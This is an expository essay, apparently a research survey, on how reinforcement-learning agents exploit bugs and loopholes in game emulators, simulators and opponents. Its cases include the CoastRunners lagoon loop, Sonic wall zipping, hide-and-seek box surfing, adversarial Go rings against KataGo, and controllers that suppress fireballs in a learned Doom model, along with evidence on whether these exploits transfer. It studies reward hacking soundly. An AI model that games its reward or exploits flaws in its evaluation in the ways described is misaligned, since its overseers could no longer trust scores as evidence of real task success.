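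Players know the treasure room curse by that name, so it is presumably part of the original game, but the bug that blocks an agent on its last life is in the library. The bug mattered in *First return, then explore* because one version of the algorithm had learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return quickly to a room's entrance. This was sensible in the original game, where the only penalty for dying is the lost life, but in the faulty library it left the agent stuck in the treasure room on its last life. The researchers avoided the problem by ending each game at the first death, which also made sacrificing lives useless.

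Another fault in the library gave the agent a reward of minus one million when its score in Montezuma's Revenge passed a million, because the counter rolled over to zero. Toromanoff and colleagues found a similar problem in BattleZone, which could get stuck so that 20 hours of random actions neither earned a point nor ended the episode. They found this by chance and thought other games probably had similar faults.

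All of these platform faults hurt the agent, while the tricks that help it appear to come from the games themselves. With so few cases, this may be a coincidence. If the pattern holds more widely, the tricks depend less on the research software than the phrase "emulator glitch" suggests, and some should work on a real console if the player's timing is good enough. None of these works tested this on one.

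In *Expert-augmented actor-critic for ViZDoom and Montezumas Revenge* (2018), trained policies exploited a previously unreported bug in some test games, scoring over 100,000 points in those games and 804,900 in one of them. The researchers describe these very high scores as occasional and left the games out of their averages. The policy from the median run completed the first level in 60% of test games, and the policy from the best run did so in 88%. As in Q\*bert, the bug seems to have been less reliable than ordinary play, though the policies had demonstrations of ordinary play to learn from and presumably none of the bug.

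Salimans and Chen's agent shows why such gaps should be interpreted cautiously. It could beat a 71,500-point demonstration but averaged only 10,000 points when they tested it with some randomness in its actions. They explain that the randomness makes the agent very unlikely to reproduce any exact sequence. The lower score reflects disruption to the whole performance, most of which did not involve exploits.

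### How well ordinary play survives a change

Trained agents, including those that play as intended, cope much worse with changes to the game than with noise in the controls. Many Atari cartridges came with alternative modes that alter speeds, hide objects or start the player at a later level. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained DQN on the default mode of four games for 50 million frames, froze its weights, and tested it zero-shot in other modes. For comparison, they trained new agents from scratch in each of those modes for the same number of frames.

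| Game and change | Default mode | Same policy after the change | Trained from scratch after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: some cars vary their speed | 31.4 | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Freeway: more and faster traffic, with buses | 31.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Freeway: the same, and a collision sends the chicken back to the start | 31.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Breakout: bricks invisible until the ball hits one | 72.5 | 43.4 | 67.6 |
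| Space Invaders: shields move sideways | 698.8 | 258.9 | 753.6 |
| Space Invaders: the same, with a wider ship | 698.8 | 140.4 | 698.5 |
| Space Invaders: aliens invisible until hit | 698.8 | 179.0 | 518.0 |
| Hero: start at level 5 | 9,034.4 | 82.1 | 1,425.2 |
| Hero: start at level 10 | 9,034.4 | 33.9 | 326.1 |

In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road. The rule "go up and avoid the cars" works in every mode, but DQN evidently learned something narrower. In the mode with buses it scored 0.2, while an agent that ignored the traffic and repeated the best single action throughout the game scored 5.0. DQN had therefore lost more than its skill in avoiding cars.

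The Hero result is less clear, because later levels are harder and the trained agent had reached only level 3 or 4. But level 5 adds very few new elements, and Farebrother and colleagues suspect that the agent had memorised paths through the early levels. If so, it relied partly on memorisation, as the Brute did, even when it wasn't exploiting a glitch.

They also tested copies of the network saved every 500,000 frames. In the two Freeway modes with heavier traffic, scores rose early in training and then fell, while the agent kept improving in the default mode, where it trained. Longer training had made its ordinary skill more specific to that mode.

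Penalising large weights and randomly switching off parts of the network during training, two standard remedies for overfitting, helped somewhat. They raised the zero-shot score from 0.2 to 5.8 in the mode with buses and from 258.9 to 456.0 in Space Invaders with moving shields, but lowered it from 43.4 to 31.0 in Breakout. The gain was larger when the agents could practise in the changed game. After another 50 million frames in the mode with buses, a network first trained with these remedies scored 25.4, against 7.5 for one trained there from scratch for 100 million frames. The first network had therefore learned something useful in the original game, though this barely showed in its zero-shot score. No one has tested an exploit this way, by letting a network that has learned to exploit the Q\*bert bug practise in an altered Q\*bert.

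When a mode is harder than the original game, it is not entirely clear why an agent's score falls. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem by making games easier. Their suite, HackAtari, edits the memory of a running game. It can stop every car in Freeway, align the drifting ice blocks in Frostbite and hold them still, or shift the shields in Space Invaders by one to three pixels. The researchers took agents trained for 200 million frames with sticky actions and ran them in the altered games without further training.

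For comparison, about 130 people each learned one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and a variation for 15 minutes each. People did better on the variation in 13 games and worse in two. The agents mostly did much worse on the variations. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard algorithms, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games.

That figure probably overstates how often agents fail. Blüml and colleagues chose these 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them. On a broader set covering 17 games, every type of agent still declined, but IMPALA's average stayed above the level of expert human players. The people in the comparison also knew what a road and a car were before they started, and had practised for longer by the time they reached the variation. None of this explains away the failure of some agents to cross a road with no moving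 traffic, but it does mean that "almost nothing transfers", the first premise of the weak-evidence view, is too strong as a general statement about Atari. It fits DQN in Hero, or in Freeway with buses, much better than IMPALA on average.

In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up or down to follow the ball, so agents learn to use the position of that paddle as a clue to the position of the ball. Maps of which pixels influence the network highlight the ball and both paddles, so the agent appears to be tracking everything relevant. Blüml and colleagues exposed the shortcut by freezing the opponent's paddle whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent. Performance dropped, even though the ball behaved exactly as before and the agent's task was no harder.

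An agent that uses this clue still returns the ball and wins points in the intended way, so the shortcut is not an exploit. But the shortcut is as tied to its environment as any bug, since it stops working when an irrelevant detail changes. Blüml and colleagues conclude that deep agents consistently learn such shortcuts, choosing the right actions for the wrong reasons. The Pong experiment supports this well because it changed one suspected clue. In many other variations, the agent may have played poorly simply because the screens were unlike any in its training, not because it relied on one particular clue.

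### When the failure of an exploit is informative

We can now replace the invented percentages in the weak-evidence argument with rough real figures. If ordinary skill survives a change with probability s, then seeing an exploit fail after that change multiplies the odds of "exploits never transfer" over "exploits transfer as often as ordinary skill" by 1/(1 − s).

The share of its score that DQN kept is a crude substitute for s, but it gives an idea of the scale. In Freeway with buses, DQN kept under 1%, so an exploit's failure there would multiply the odds by only about 1.01. In Freeway with cars that vary their speed, it kept half, for a factor of two. In Asterix with sticky actions, it kept 89%, for a factor of about nine, though the 89% comes from retrained agents and a frozen policy might have kept less. Where normal play also collapses, an exploit's failure is weak evidence about exploits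 in particular. Small disturbances that a competent player can handle are far better tests, because dependence on detail is then the only explanation left for an exploit's failure.

Evidence from small disturbances supports the environment-bound view fairly well for one class of exploit, tricks that need exact timing or an exact starting state. These appear to break more easily than ordinary play, judging by the Q\*bert bug, the Brute and the occasional windfalls in Montezuma's Revenge. There is no comparable evidence for loopholes such as enemy baiting, but there is reason to expect them to hold up better because they depend on rules instead of timing.

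When an agent relies on a loophole, its total score on a changed game doesn't show whether it can still do the intended task. Blüml and colleagues mention that agents in Kangaroo prioritize killing enemies over rescuing the mother kangaroo's child, and one of their variations removes the monkeys and the coconuts they throw. An agent that gets its points from punching monkeys will score less in that variation, even if it can still reach the child. Testing whether it can would require counting rescues and punches separately.

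The missing experiment for Q\*bert is fairly simple. It would run the frozen network with sticky actions and count how often the platforms start to blink and how often the agent completes the first level. If the blinking stopped but the agent still finished the level, sticky actions would have disrupted the exploit but not the agent's ordinary play. Replaying a successful game with exact controls would confirm that the bug could still be triggered.

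The choice of software matters for such a test. HackAtari runs the original program and edits its memory, so the original bugs should still be present unless an edit removes them. *JAXtari* (2026), an Atari environment designed to be easy to modify, offers changes to Montezuma's Revenge that are relevant to the key trick, including higher jumps, a faster player and a skull that bounces in the middle of the screen. But an environment that recreates a game in new code may not reproduce the original bugs, so an exploit could fail there even before the experimenter changes the game.

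## Exploits tied to a place, a game engine or an opponent

Delayed starts and sticky actions disturb an agent's timing but don't change a game's levels, physics or opponents, so they cannot show whether an exploit depends on any of those. Better evidence comes from a boat race, *Sonic the Hedgehog*, a hide-and-seek simulator and the board game Go. The exploits depended on things ranging from one stretch of water to a weakness shared by several separately built programs. Go is the only one of the four cases where researchers ran the exploiting policy unchanged against something new and counted how often the exploit worked.

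### The lagoon in CoastRunners

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, although most people would say the goal is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. Clark and Amodei assumed the score would reflect that goal, so they included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20% more than human players.

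Part of this exploit belongs to the scoring rule and part to the lagoon. Suppose a loop contains n targets worth v points each and takes τ seconds, the episode lasts T seconds, and racing properly earns at most P points. Circling then beats racing when

nvT/τ > P.

The scoring rule sets v and gives no points for finishing, which could be true of any track. The layout sets n, P and the shortest possible τ, although completing a lap before the targets reappear has no advantage. Moving the targets could therefore have made finishing the race the better strategy, as Dung pointed out.

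OpenAI reports no test of the agent on another track, so we can only infer how it would have behaved there. Even on a track with an exploitable loop, the agent might have missed it without further training, because it had learned to steer and time its turns in one lagoon. A newly trained agent would be more likely to find the loop, but it would be rediscovering the exploit rather than transferring it.

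As a possible remedy, Clark and Amodei considered training an agent on many similar games so that it could infer a "common sense" reward function for the new one. Since a typical racing game is about finishing, the inferred reward might favour finishing over the peculiarities of CoastRunners' scoring. They warned that the inference could be wrong. An agent trained on many racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road hardly matters in a new setting where the stakes are higher. And if a neural network infers the reward, it may give high reward to strange situations that serve no sensible goal.

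In the road example, the small penalty may be reasonable in every training game. The mistake comes from something the games share, so adding more games of the same kind would not correct it.

### Walls in Sonic the Hedgehog

OpenAI's announcement of the *Retro Contest* (2018) includes an example of a policy that slips through the walls of a Sonic level, which lets it move right and score more. The policy was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. OpenAI does not name the level or report whether the policy could do the same elsewhere.

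This is a pity, because the contest was about transfer. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) describes a benchmark of 58 saved starting points, each at the beginning of a different level in one of three Sonic games. The benchmark reserves 11 levels for testing. Each test level comes from a zone with more than one level, so it contains mostly objects and textures that also appear in training, but in a new layout.

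Every level uses the same reward function. The reward is proportional to Sonic's horizontal distance from the start and reaches 9,000 at the end of the level, with a bonus of up to 1,000 for speed. A player who has to go left to get around a wall therefore loses reward until they make up the lost ground. In one level of the Labyrinth Zone, this detour takes an average player 20 to 30 seconds. An agent that could slip through the wall would avoid the detour, as it would on any level with a wall in the way.

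The bug also seems to extend well beyond one level. Expert players call fast movement through walls "zipping", and a contributor to the forum TASVideos writes that almost every stage of *Sonic 3 & Knuckles* has a huge zipping glitch. In the original game, according to NintyConservation's *Sonic the Hedgehog (Genesis)*, pressing a direction while Sonic is inside a wall sends him the opposite way. Aglar writes in *Submission #3378* that record runs of Sonic games have improved mainly because players found more places to zip. So the rule that moves Sonic through walls is part of the engine, but the places where he can get into a wall depend on the level, and people had to look for them.

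Aglar does not count a related effect, ejection from a wall, as a glitch, because it results from normal collision detection. OpenAI does not say which effect its policy used, but zipping is a plausible guess.

A Kotaku article says the policy's glitch occurs in the game's "water zones", which would mean more than one level. But it also says the agent earned reward for defeating enemies and collecting rings, which is not how the benchmark gives reward, so the plural is weak evidence that the glitch works in several levels. The article is more useful on the wall-climbing robots that Lehman and colleagues describe, because it adds that players had built the walls themselves. That exploit evidently did not depend on a wall placed by the game's designers.

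Neither the benchmark report nor OpenAI's account of the contest results mentions the Sonic wall glitch. A participant's report, *OpenAI Retro Contest Analysis* (2018), describes early runs on a test level that OpenAI had revealed, where the agents struggle with crabs, spiked balls and a spring. None of them gets past an obstacle by going through a wall. So there is no good evidence that the glitch appeared on an unseen level, and no measurement showing that it failed on one.

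OpenAI concluded from the results that "one can't cheat through this problem". By cheating it meant that contestants might win with tricks specific to the competition instead of general learning methods, not that an agent might slip through walls. The scores could not be used to detect wall glitches, because an agent earns the same distance reward whether it runs to a place or slips through a wall to get there. They only put a rough limit on how much the glitch could help. The winning team averaged 4,692 out of a possible 10,000 on 11 new levels, after its agent had practised on each, so it had no wall trick that reliably carried Sonic to the end of the levels.

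Ordinary skill transferred partially. When Nichol and colleagues trained PPO from scratch on each test level for a million steps, it averaged 1,489 points over that period. A network first trained jointly on the other 47 levels averaged 3,128 with the same practice. People averaged 7,438. The benefit of joint training varied by level. It raised the score from 2,478 to 8,769 on the test level from Green Hill Zone, but on the one from Star Light Zone the score fell from 2,134 to 1,445. Joint training ran for hundreds of millions of steps, but after the first few million, the network's performance on the test levels before any practice on them barely improved.

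With results this mixed, researchers would learn little about exploits from one failure of the wall glitch on one new level. They would need to count wall crossings on many levels, separately from distance. The contest software can read values such as the score from the console's memory, so it could probably record Sonic's position the same way and compare it with a map of the walls.

### Box surfing in hide-and-seek

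In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. During the first 40% of each episode, the seekers could not move and no agent earned reward. After that, hiders received +1 at each step if all were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers received the opposite.

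Each team's improvements gave the other something new to overcome. After about 25 million episodes, hiders began building forts out of boxes. By about 100 million, seekers had learned to climb in with ramps, and by about 110 million, hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there. Baker and colleagues thought this would be the last stage. But by 380 million, seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box, and ride the box to the fort.

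This "box surfing" works because an agent's move action pushes on its own body whether or not it is touching the ground, and a box moves with the agent gripping it. A seeker can therefore stand on a box, grip it, and move itself and the box together. Hiders eventually responded by locking all the boxes before building a fort.

Box surfing is a borderline exploit because the seeker still performs the intended task of finding the hiders, but moves in a way nobody intended. Baker and colleagues list surfing and hiders leaving the play area behind a shield of boxes as cases where agents exploited small inaccuracies, but treat climbing a ramp as ordinary tool use.

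Seekers could surf in many different layouts because the rule about movement never changed. The simulator generated new walls and rooms for each episode and varied the number of boxes, the team sizes and everyone's starting positions. This supports the shared-flaw view's claim that an exploit can keep working when the states change if the dynamics it needs stay the same. However, Baker and colleagues do not report how often surfing succeeded or whether some layouts prevented it.

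They also trained new agents with less variation:

| Walls | Other conditions | Stages of strategy that emerged |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Everything else varied | 6 |
| Random | One agent per team | 6 |
| Random | One agent per team, seven boxes of fixed shape | 6 |
| None | Everything else varied | 4 |
| None | One agent per team | 2 |
| None | One agent per team, seven boxes of fixed shape | 2 |
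| None | The same, with fixed starting positions | 2 |

Surfing is the fifth stage, so it emerged only with random walls. This is the opposite of what one would expect if varied layouts were enough to remove exploits. But the table compares random walls with no walls, not with fixed ones, so the presence of walls may have mattered more than their variation. The agents in the runs that stopped at two stages also never reached the contest over ramps that had led to surfing.

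Baker and colleagues tested trained policies zero-shot with up to six hiders, or with more ramps or boxes than in training. The hiders' reward declined gradually, which suggests that much of their ordinary play survived. The researchers also replaced the last layer of the agents' network and trained them further on five new tasks built from the same kinds of objects. Experience of hide-and-seek helped slightly on three of the five. Surfing might have been useful in one of those three, which required an agent to cross between doorless rooms containing boxes and ramps. However, neither the zero-shot tests nor the new tasks counted how often agents surfed.

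In one variant of the game, agents rediscovered a trick after the reward rule changed. Seekers earned reward for collecting food, and the researchers hoped that hiders would build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers could not move, then walled them in. Baker and colleagues tried three versions of a penalty for hiders that went too near the outer walls, and new agents found a form of the trick under all of them. Agents needed about 35 billion samples to find it with no penalty, 70 billion with a penalty after the preparation phase, and 140 billion with a penalty throughout. The trick evidently depended on the rule that kept the seekers still, and the penalty only delayed its discovery.

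### A Go policy against other programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The opponent's reply determines the next position a player faces, so for that player the opponent is part of the environment's dynamics. Changing the opponent therefore changes the environment, even though the rules stay the same.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a policy, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. The adversary used a similar search but used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

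Their first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then prohibited KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and the same adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

Training again against the defended program produced a second exploit. The new adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo usually predicts with over 99% confidence that it will win, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary plays legal moves and wins as its makers intended, so it exploits only the opponent. It isn't a strong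 player, since human amateurs beat it.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, later ran the same adversary against a Go program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer. Combining the two studies gives an unusually direct record of one exploit against several opponents, with no further training:

| Opponent | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|
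| KataGo, 4,096 visits | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| KataGo, 10 million visits | 72% of 50 |
| Leela Zero | 8 of 132 (6.1%) |
| ELF OpenGo | 5 of 142 (3.5%) |
| Vision-transformer program, 512 visits | 2.5% |
| KataGo after a patch, 32 visits | 0 of 50 |

The small percentages are still evidence of transfer, because a player that loses to amateurs should almost never beat these programs by ordinary means. But the exploit lost most of its success when the opponent changed. Ordinary skill transferred much better. KataGo learned by playing itself, yet it beat both Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Competent play could still beat the new opponents, so the exploit's poor results are informative by the standard that the Atari comparisons suggest.

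Part of the drop occurred because the adversary's search still predicted KataGo's replies when it played other programs, so it often mispredicted their moves. Transfer was also uneven between versions of KataGo. An adversary that Wang and colleagues trained against the latest version did well against one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not against a much earlier one.

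Tests with human players avoided this limitation. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to use the ring strategy without a computer's help. He won over 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. He also beat Leela Zero when it was using 100,000 visits per move. Other people have since used the strategy against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

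Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo therefore had the weakness, even though the adversary seldom exploited it. Much of the adversary's failure came from playing the wrong moves against them. It could not adjust its moves to a new opponent, as a person who understood the idea could.

Go also helps answer an objection to the shared-flaw view, which is that a flaw is hard to identify without first checking whether the exploit works. Researchers can set up a ring of stones on the board and see whether a program judges it correctly, without playing the adversary. Tseng and colleagues found that their vision-transformer program misjudged such positions even on an 11×11 board (the standard size is 19×19).

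Tseng and colleagues built the vision transformer program to find out why the weakness was so common. All the affected programs with published designs used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which would fail on large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board more directly, but theirs still lost 78% of games, at 65,536 visits, to an adversary trained further against it. They conclude that convolution is not the cause and think a likely one is self-play, in which a program meets only an opponent with the same blind spots, though they do not rule out a more general limitation of deep learning. If self-play is the cause, programs trained by the same method can share a flaw even when their developers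 did not share a trained network.

### Defences that stop one version of the Go exploit

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with the ring attack under way. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that used 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against patched networks, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

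Tseng and colleagues found the same pattern in later versions. Newly trained ring attacks won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 56% against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. Another adversary exploited an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 network. It induced KataGo to give away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

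They also tried alternating attack and defence for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the adversaries from the first eight rounds, but the adversary from the ninth won 42% of games against it even at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, which had never trained against the intermediate defenders, won 81% of games at 512 visits after using less than 5% of the defender's training compute. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence made some attacks harder.

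To a human player, the rings in these attacks differ only slightly and are about equally easy to defend against. The networks learned to resist particular kinds of ring without learning the general principle. How far the exploit transfers therefore depends on how broadly one defines it, because a patch can stop one trained adversary but leave the wider weakness for another to find. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually remove the weakness, but over their nine rounds, producing the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as the defence.

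## Exploits of physics simulators and learned simulators in the real system

In Go, researchers needed a special experiment to find out whether the ring attack worked on other programs. In robotics the equivalent test is routine, because a controller trained in a simulator is of little use until someone runs it on the robot, often with no further training. These runs are the most direct measurements of what happens to a simulator exploit outside its simulator, although in some of them the "real system" is a video game or a second simulator.

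### How simulators create free energy

A physics simulator advances in short time steps. At each step it calculates the forces, then moves everything as though those forces stayed constant until the next step. The resulting error grows with how much the forces change within a step.

In 1994 Karl Sims published virtual creatures, bodies made of blocks that evolved in a simulator. As Lehman and colleagues recount, the simulator first used Euler's method, the simplest scheme of this kind. A mass on a spring shows what can go wrong. If the mass has position x, velocity v and angular frequency ω, a step of length h gives

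x_new = x + hv and v_new = v − hω²x.

The energy per unit of mass is E = ½(v² + ω²x²), and putting in the new values gives

E_new = (1 + h²ω²)E.

A frictionless spring would keep the same energy, but one simulated with Euler's method gains some at every step, and the gain grows with the square of the frequency. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a mass that oscillates once a second gains about 4% in energy per second, while one that oscillates ten times a second ends each second with about fifty times the energy it started with. Sims evolved creatures to swim, and some twitched small body parts very quickly, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Euler's method had worked well for typical motion, so the error went unnoticed until evolution favoured fast twitching.

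Contact between objects is another source of free energy. A body moving at speed v covers a distance vh in a time step of length h, so it can be inside the floor before the simulator detects a collision. The simulator then pushes it out. If the force acts like a spring of stiffness k, it can give the body up to ½k(vh)² of energy that nothing in the simulated world supplied, and doubling the time step can quadruple that amount.

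Lehman and colleagues describe simulated soft robots that evolved to exploit the force that pushes a body back out of the floor. To save computation, the simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which made the steps so long that their lowest cells sank into the floor undetected. The corrective push then made them vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. The exploit depended on both the contact force and the rule for choosing the time step. The researchers fixed it by adjusting that rule, setting a larger minimum body size and adding damping at the ground.

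The simulated aircraft's perfect landings came from numerical overflow, in which a calculation is accurate until a number exceeds the largest value the computer can store, and is then wildly wrong. Other errors come from physics that the programmers left out. In one case, an evolutionary search for low-energy arrangements of carbon put every atom at the same point in space, which the energy model did not forbid. The physicists patched the model, and the search quickly found an arrangement that broke another physical law.

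Lehman and colleagues do not report any attempt to build the twitching swimmers or the sinking robots. We can safely infer that they would fail in reality, because real water and floors do not create energy.

### A quadruped mapped in simulation and reality

Mouret and colleagues did measure the loss, on a small four-legged robot with eight motors. Two numbers between 0 and 1, p₁ and p₂, determine its whole gait. At time t, motor i aims for the angle

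α(i, t) = (5π/12)·[dir(i)·p₁ − p₂·sin(2πt − φ(i))],

where dir(i) is 1 or −1 depending on the leg, and φ(i) is 0 for the upper motor of a leg and π/2 for the lower one. So p₁ sets the posture and p₂ the size of the swing. The score is the distance the robot covers in ten seconds.

Researchers ran an evolutionary algorithm in simulation ten times and tested the best controller from each run on the robot. The robot walked an average of 1,294 mm in simulation and 411 mm in reality. The standard deviation was 55 mm in simulation and 425 mm in reality, which suggests that some controllers made the real robot walk fairly well while others hardly moved it.

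Mouret and colleagues attribute most of the gap between simulation and the real robot to contact and instability. The simulator did not model slipping feet accurately enough, so any gait that relied on complicated ground contact behaved differently on the robot. Fast gaits that keep the robot off balance also magnify small errors.

Only two numbers defined each gait, so they could map nearly every possible gait. They ran 5,500 trials on the real robot, interpolated between them, and ran another 5,500 in simulation. The simulated map has four main peaks. The real one is noisier but seems to have only one important peak, which overlaps with part of one simulated peak. In one corner of the map, gaits did very well in simulation and very badly on the robot, and an optimiser that lands there produces a typical reality gap. But many gaits covered more than 900 mm in both. These were about as good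 as hand-tuned gaits and looked much the same in simulation as on the robot.

This test is informative by the standard of the Atari comparisons, because some ordinary walking clearly worked on the robot too. However, the researchers found the region of good gaits by looking at both maps, so the region shows that transferable gaits exist but not how often a gait that looks legitimate in the simulator would work on the robot. Not every bad transfer involves an exploit in the full sense. Choosing the highest score out of thousands favours gaits whose simulation errors happen to raise their scores (simulation optimisation bias), even when no gait relies on a glitch as blatant as free energy.

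Mouret and colleagues used the maps to check their transferability function, which scores how closely a gait's simulation matches reality. They calculated it in two ways, from the difference in distance covered and from the squared distances between the simulated and real robots' paths. Both versions rated the misleading corner as unreliable and much of the peak shared by the two maps as reliable.

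Nobody can afford thousands of real trials for a more complicated robot, so the algorithm has to estimate the function as it goes:

1. It describes each gait by three measurements from the simulation: the distance covered, the average height of the robot's centre and the direction the robot faces at the end.
2. Every 20 generations, it runs one gait on the real robot, choosing the one that differs most from the rest, and records how far the real path departs from the simulated one.
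3. It predicts the mismatch for an untested gait by averaging the recorded mismatches, giving more weight to gaits with similar measurements.
4. It searches for gaits that combine a long simulated distance with a small predicted mismatch.

Predicting the real distance directly would amount to building a new simulator from only a handful of trials.

*Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (Cully and Mouret, 2013) reports that the method found a gait covering 1.19 m in simulation and 1.09 m in reality, using 11 tests on this robot and 200,000 evaluations in simulation. The method beat both optimising directly on the robot and optimising in simulation and then adjusting the result on the robot. However, it missed the best gaits on both maps, which covered about 1.5 m. That 11 tests were enough suggests that the simulator's errors were concentrated in recognisable kinds of gait,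 at least for a controller with two parameters.

### A controller trained inside a model of Doom

Engineers wrote the quadruped's simulator from the laws of mechanics. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) instead used a neural network trained to predict the video game *Doom* as its simulator. In the level it used, Take Cover, monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs, and the player can only move left or right to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

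The experiment had five steps:

1. A program that chose moves at random played 10,000 games, and the researchers recorded them.
2. A network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, z.
3. A second network, M, learned to predict the next z, and whether the player would die, from the current z, the move and its own memory of earlier frames.
4. A very simple controller, with 1,088 weights, learned to survive inside M. The real game did not run at all during this step.
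5. The researchers ran the finished controller in the real game with no further training.

In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that stopped M's monsters from firing at all during some games. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller's movements made it disappear. Neither trick works in the real game. M was trained only on random play, so its predictions were unreliable in situations that random play rarely produced, and training steered the controller towards those situations because the controller survived longer in them.

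The controller also receives the internal state of M, the model that simulates the game. Of its 1,088 inputs, each with its own weight, only 64 describe the current frame, and the other 1,024 come from M's memory. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to showing a player the internal state of the game engine, which makes it much easier to find moves that push the engine into a favourable state.

To counter this, they made M more random. For each of the 64 numbers that describe the next frame, M gives a weighted mixture of five bell curves. The program picks one curve at random according to the weights, then draws a value from it. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how random this is. It changes each weight π to one proportional to π^(1/τ), and it widens or narrows the curves.

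As an invented example, suppose one curve, with a weight of 10%, represents the monster firing, and another, with a weight of 90%, represents it not firing. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of firing falls to about 1%, and at 0.1 to about three in ten billion. At 1.15, it rises to about 13%.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and ran each of them in 100 real games:

| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
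|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

A player that moves at random scores 210 ± 108 in the real game, so the controller trained at the lowest temperature did no better than chance, and perhaps slightly worse.

That controller is different from the one that made fireballs disappear. At a temperature of 0.10, M's monsters never fire whatever the controller does, because M never switches to the curves in which a fireball forms. Almost any controller would get a near-perfect score there without a trick, and none could learn to dodge. The fall from 2,086 to 193 is therefore a measured failure to transfer, but for a controller that had never encountered a fireball in training. Ha and Schmidhuber give no separate real-game score for the controller that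 extinguished fireballs, so its failure is inferred from the absence of the fault in the real game.

Raising the temperature to 1.15 made monsters fire again, so dodging was worth learning. The extra randomness also made M harder to manipulate, because a movement that suppressed a fireball after one series of random draws might not do so after another, while dodging would work in both cases. At this temperature M was harder to survive in than the game, which would explain why the controller scored higher in the game. At 1.30 M was so unpredictable that the controller learned a more cautious style with a lower average score.

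This explanation is convincing, but the exact numbers are less certain. Wellmer and Kwok (2021) say in a footnote to *Dropout's Dream Land* that they could not reproduce the temperature results. A controller trained in their own version of the model, without temperature adjustment, scored 849 in the real game, close to the 868 in the table.

Wellmer and Kwok tried a different kind of randomness, related to domain randomisation. At every step they switched off a random part of the learned model M, so that the controller never faced quite the same model twice. The controller's score in the real game rose from 849 to 933 on Take Cover and from 388 to 610 on a car-racing game. In the racing game, the version of M trained for this purpose predicted the game less accurately than the ordinary version, so better prediction cannot explain the improvement there. Wellmer and Kwok suspect that the ordinary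 model was easier to exploit, but they did not identify a particular exploit.

### Learned simulators in 2026

Policies still exploit learned simulators, and the clearest recent measurements come from simulations of a legged robot. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examined a published neural network that predicts the movements of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Singh rebuilt the network, trained three copies on ten recorded episodes of walking, and trained a policy inside each. Singh then tested the policies in a separate model of the robot, built by hand in the MuJoCo physics simulator, and did not use a real robot.

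| Where the policy trained | Return inside the learned simulator | Test episodes that ended in a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt copy 1 | 5.13 | 100% |
| Rebuilt copy 2 | 3.95 | 100% |
| Rebuilt copy 3 | 3.79 | 100% |
| Original network | 2.07 | 10% |

The policies that always fell had the highest returns in training, although the returns are not strictly comparable because the original network subtracts a penalty when its predictions are uncertain and the three copies do not. The falls can still be compared, and the test was fair for ordinary walking, since a policy released by the original developers fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in the same MuJoCo model.

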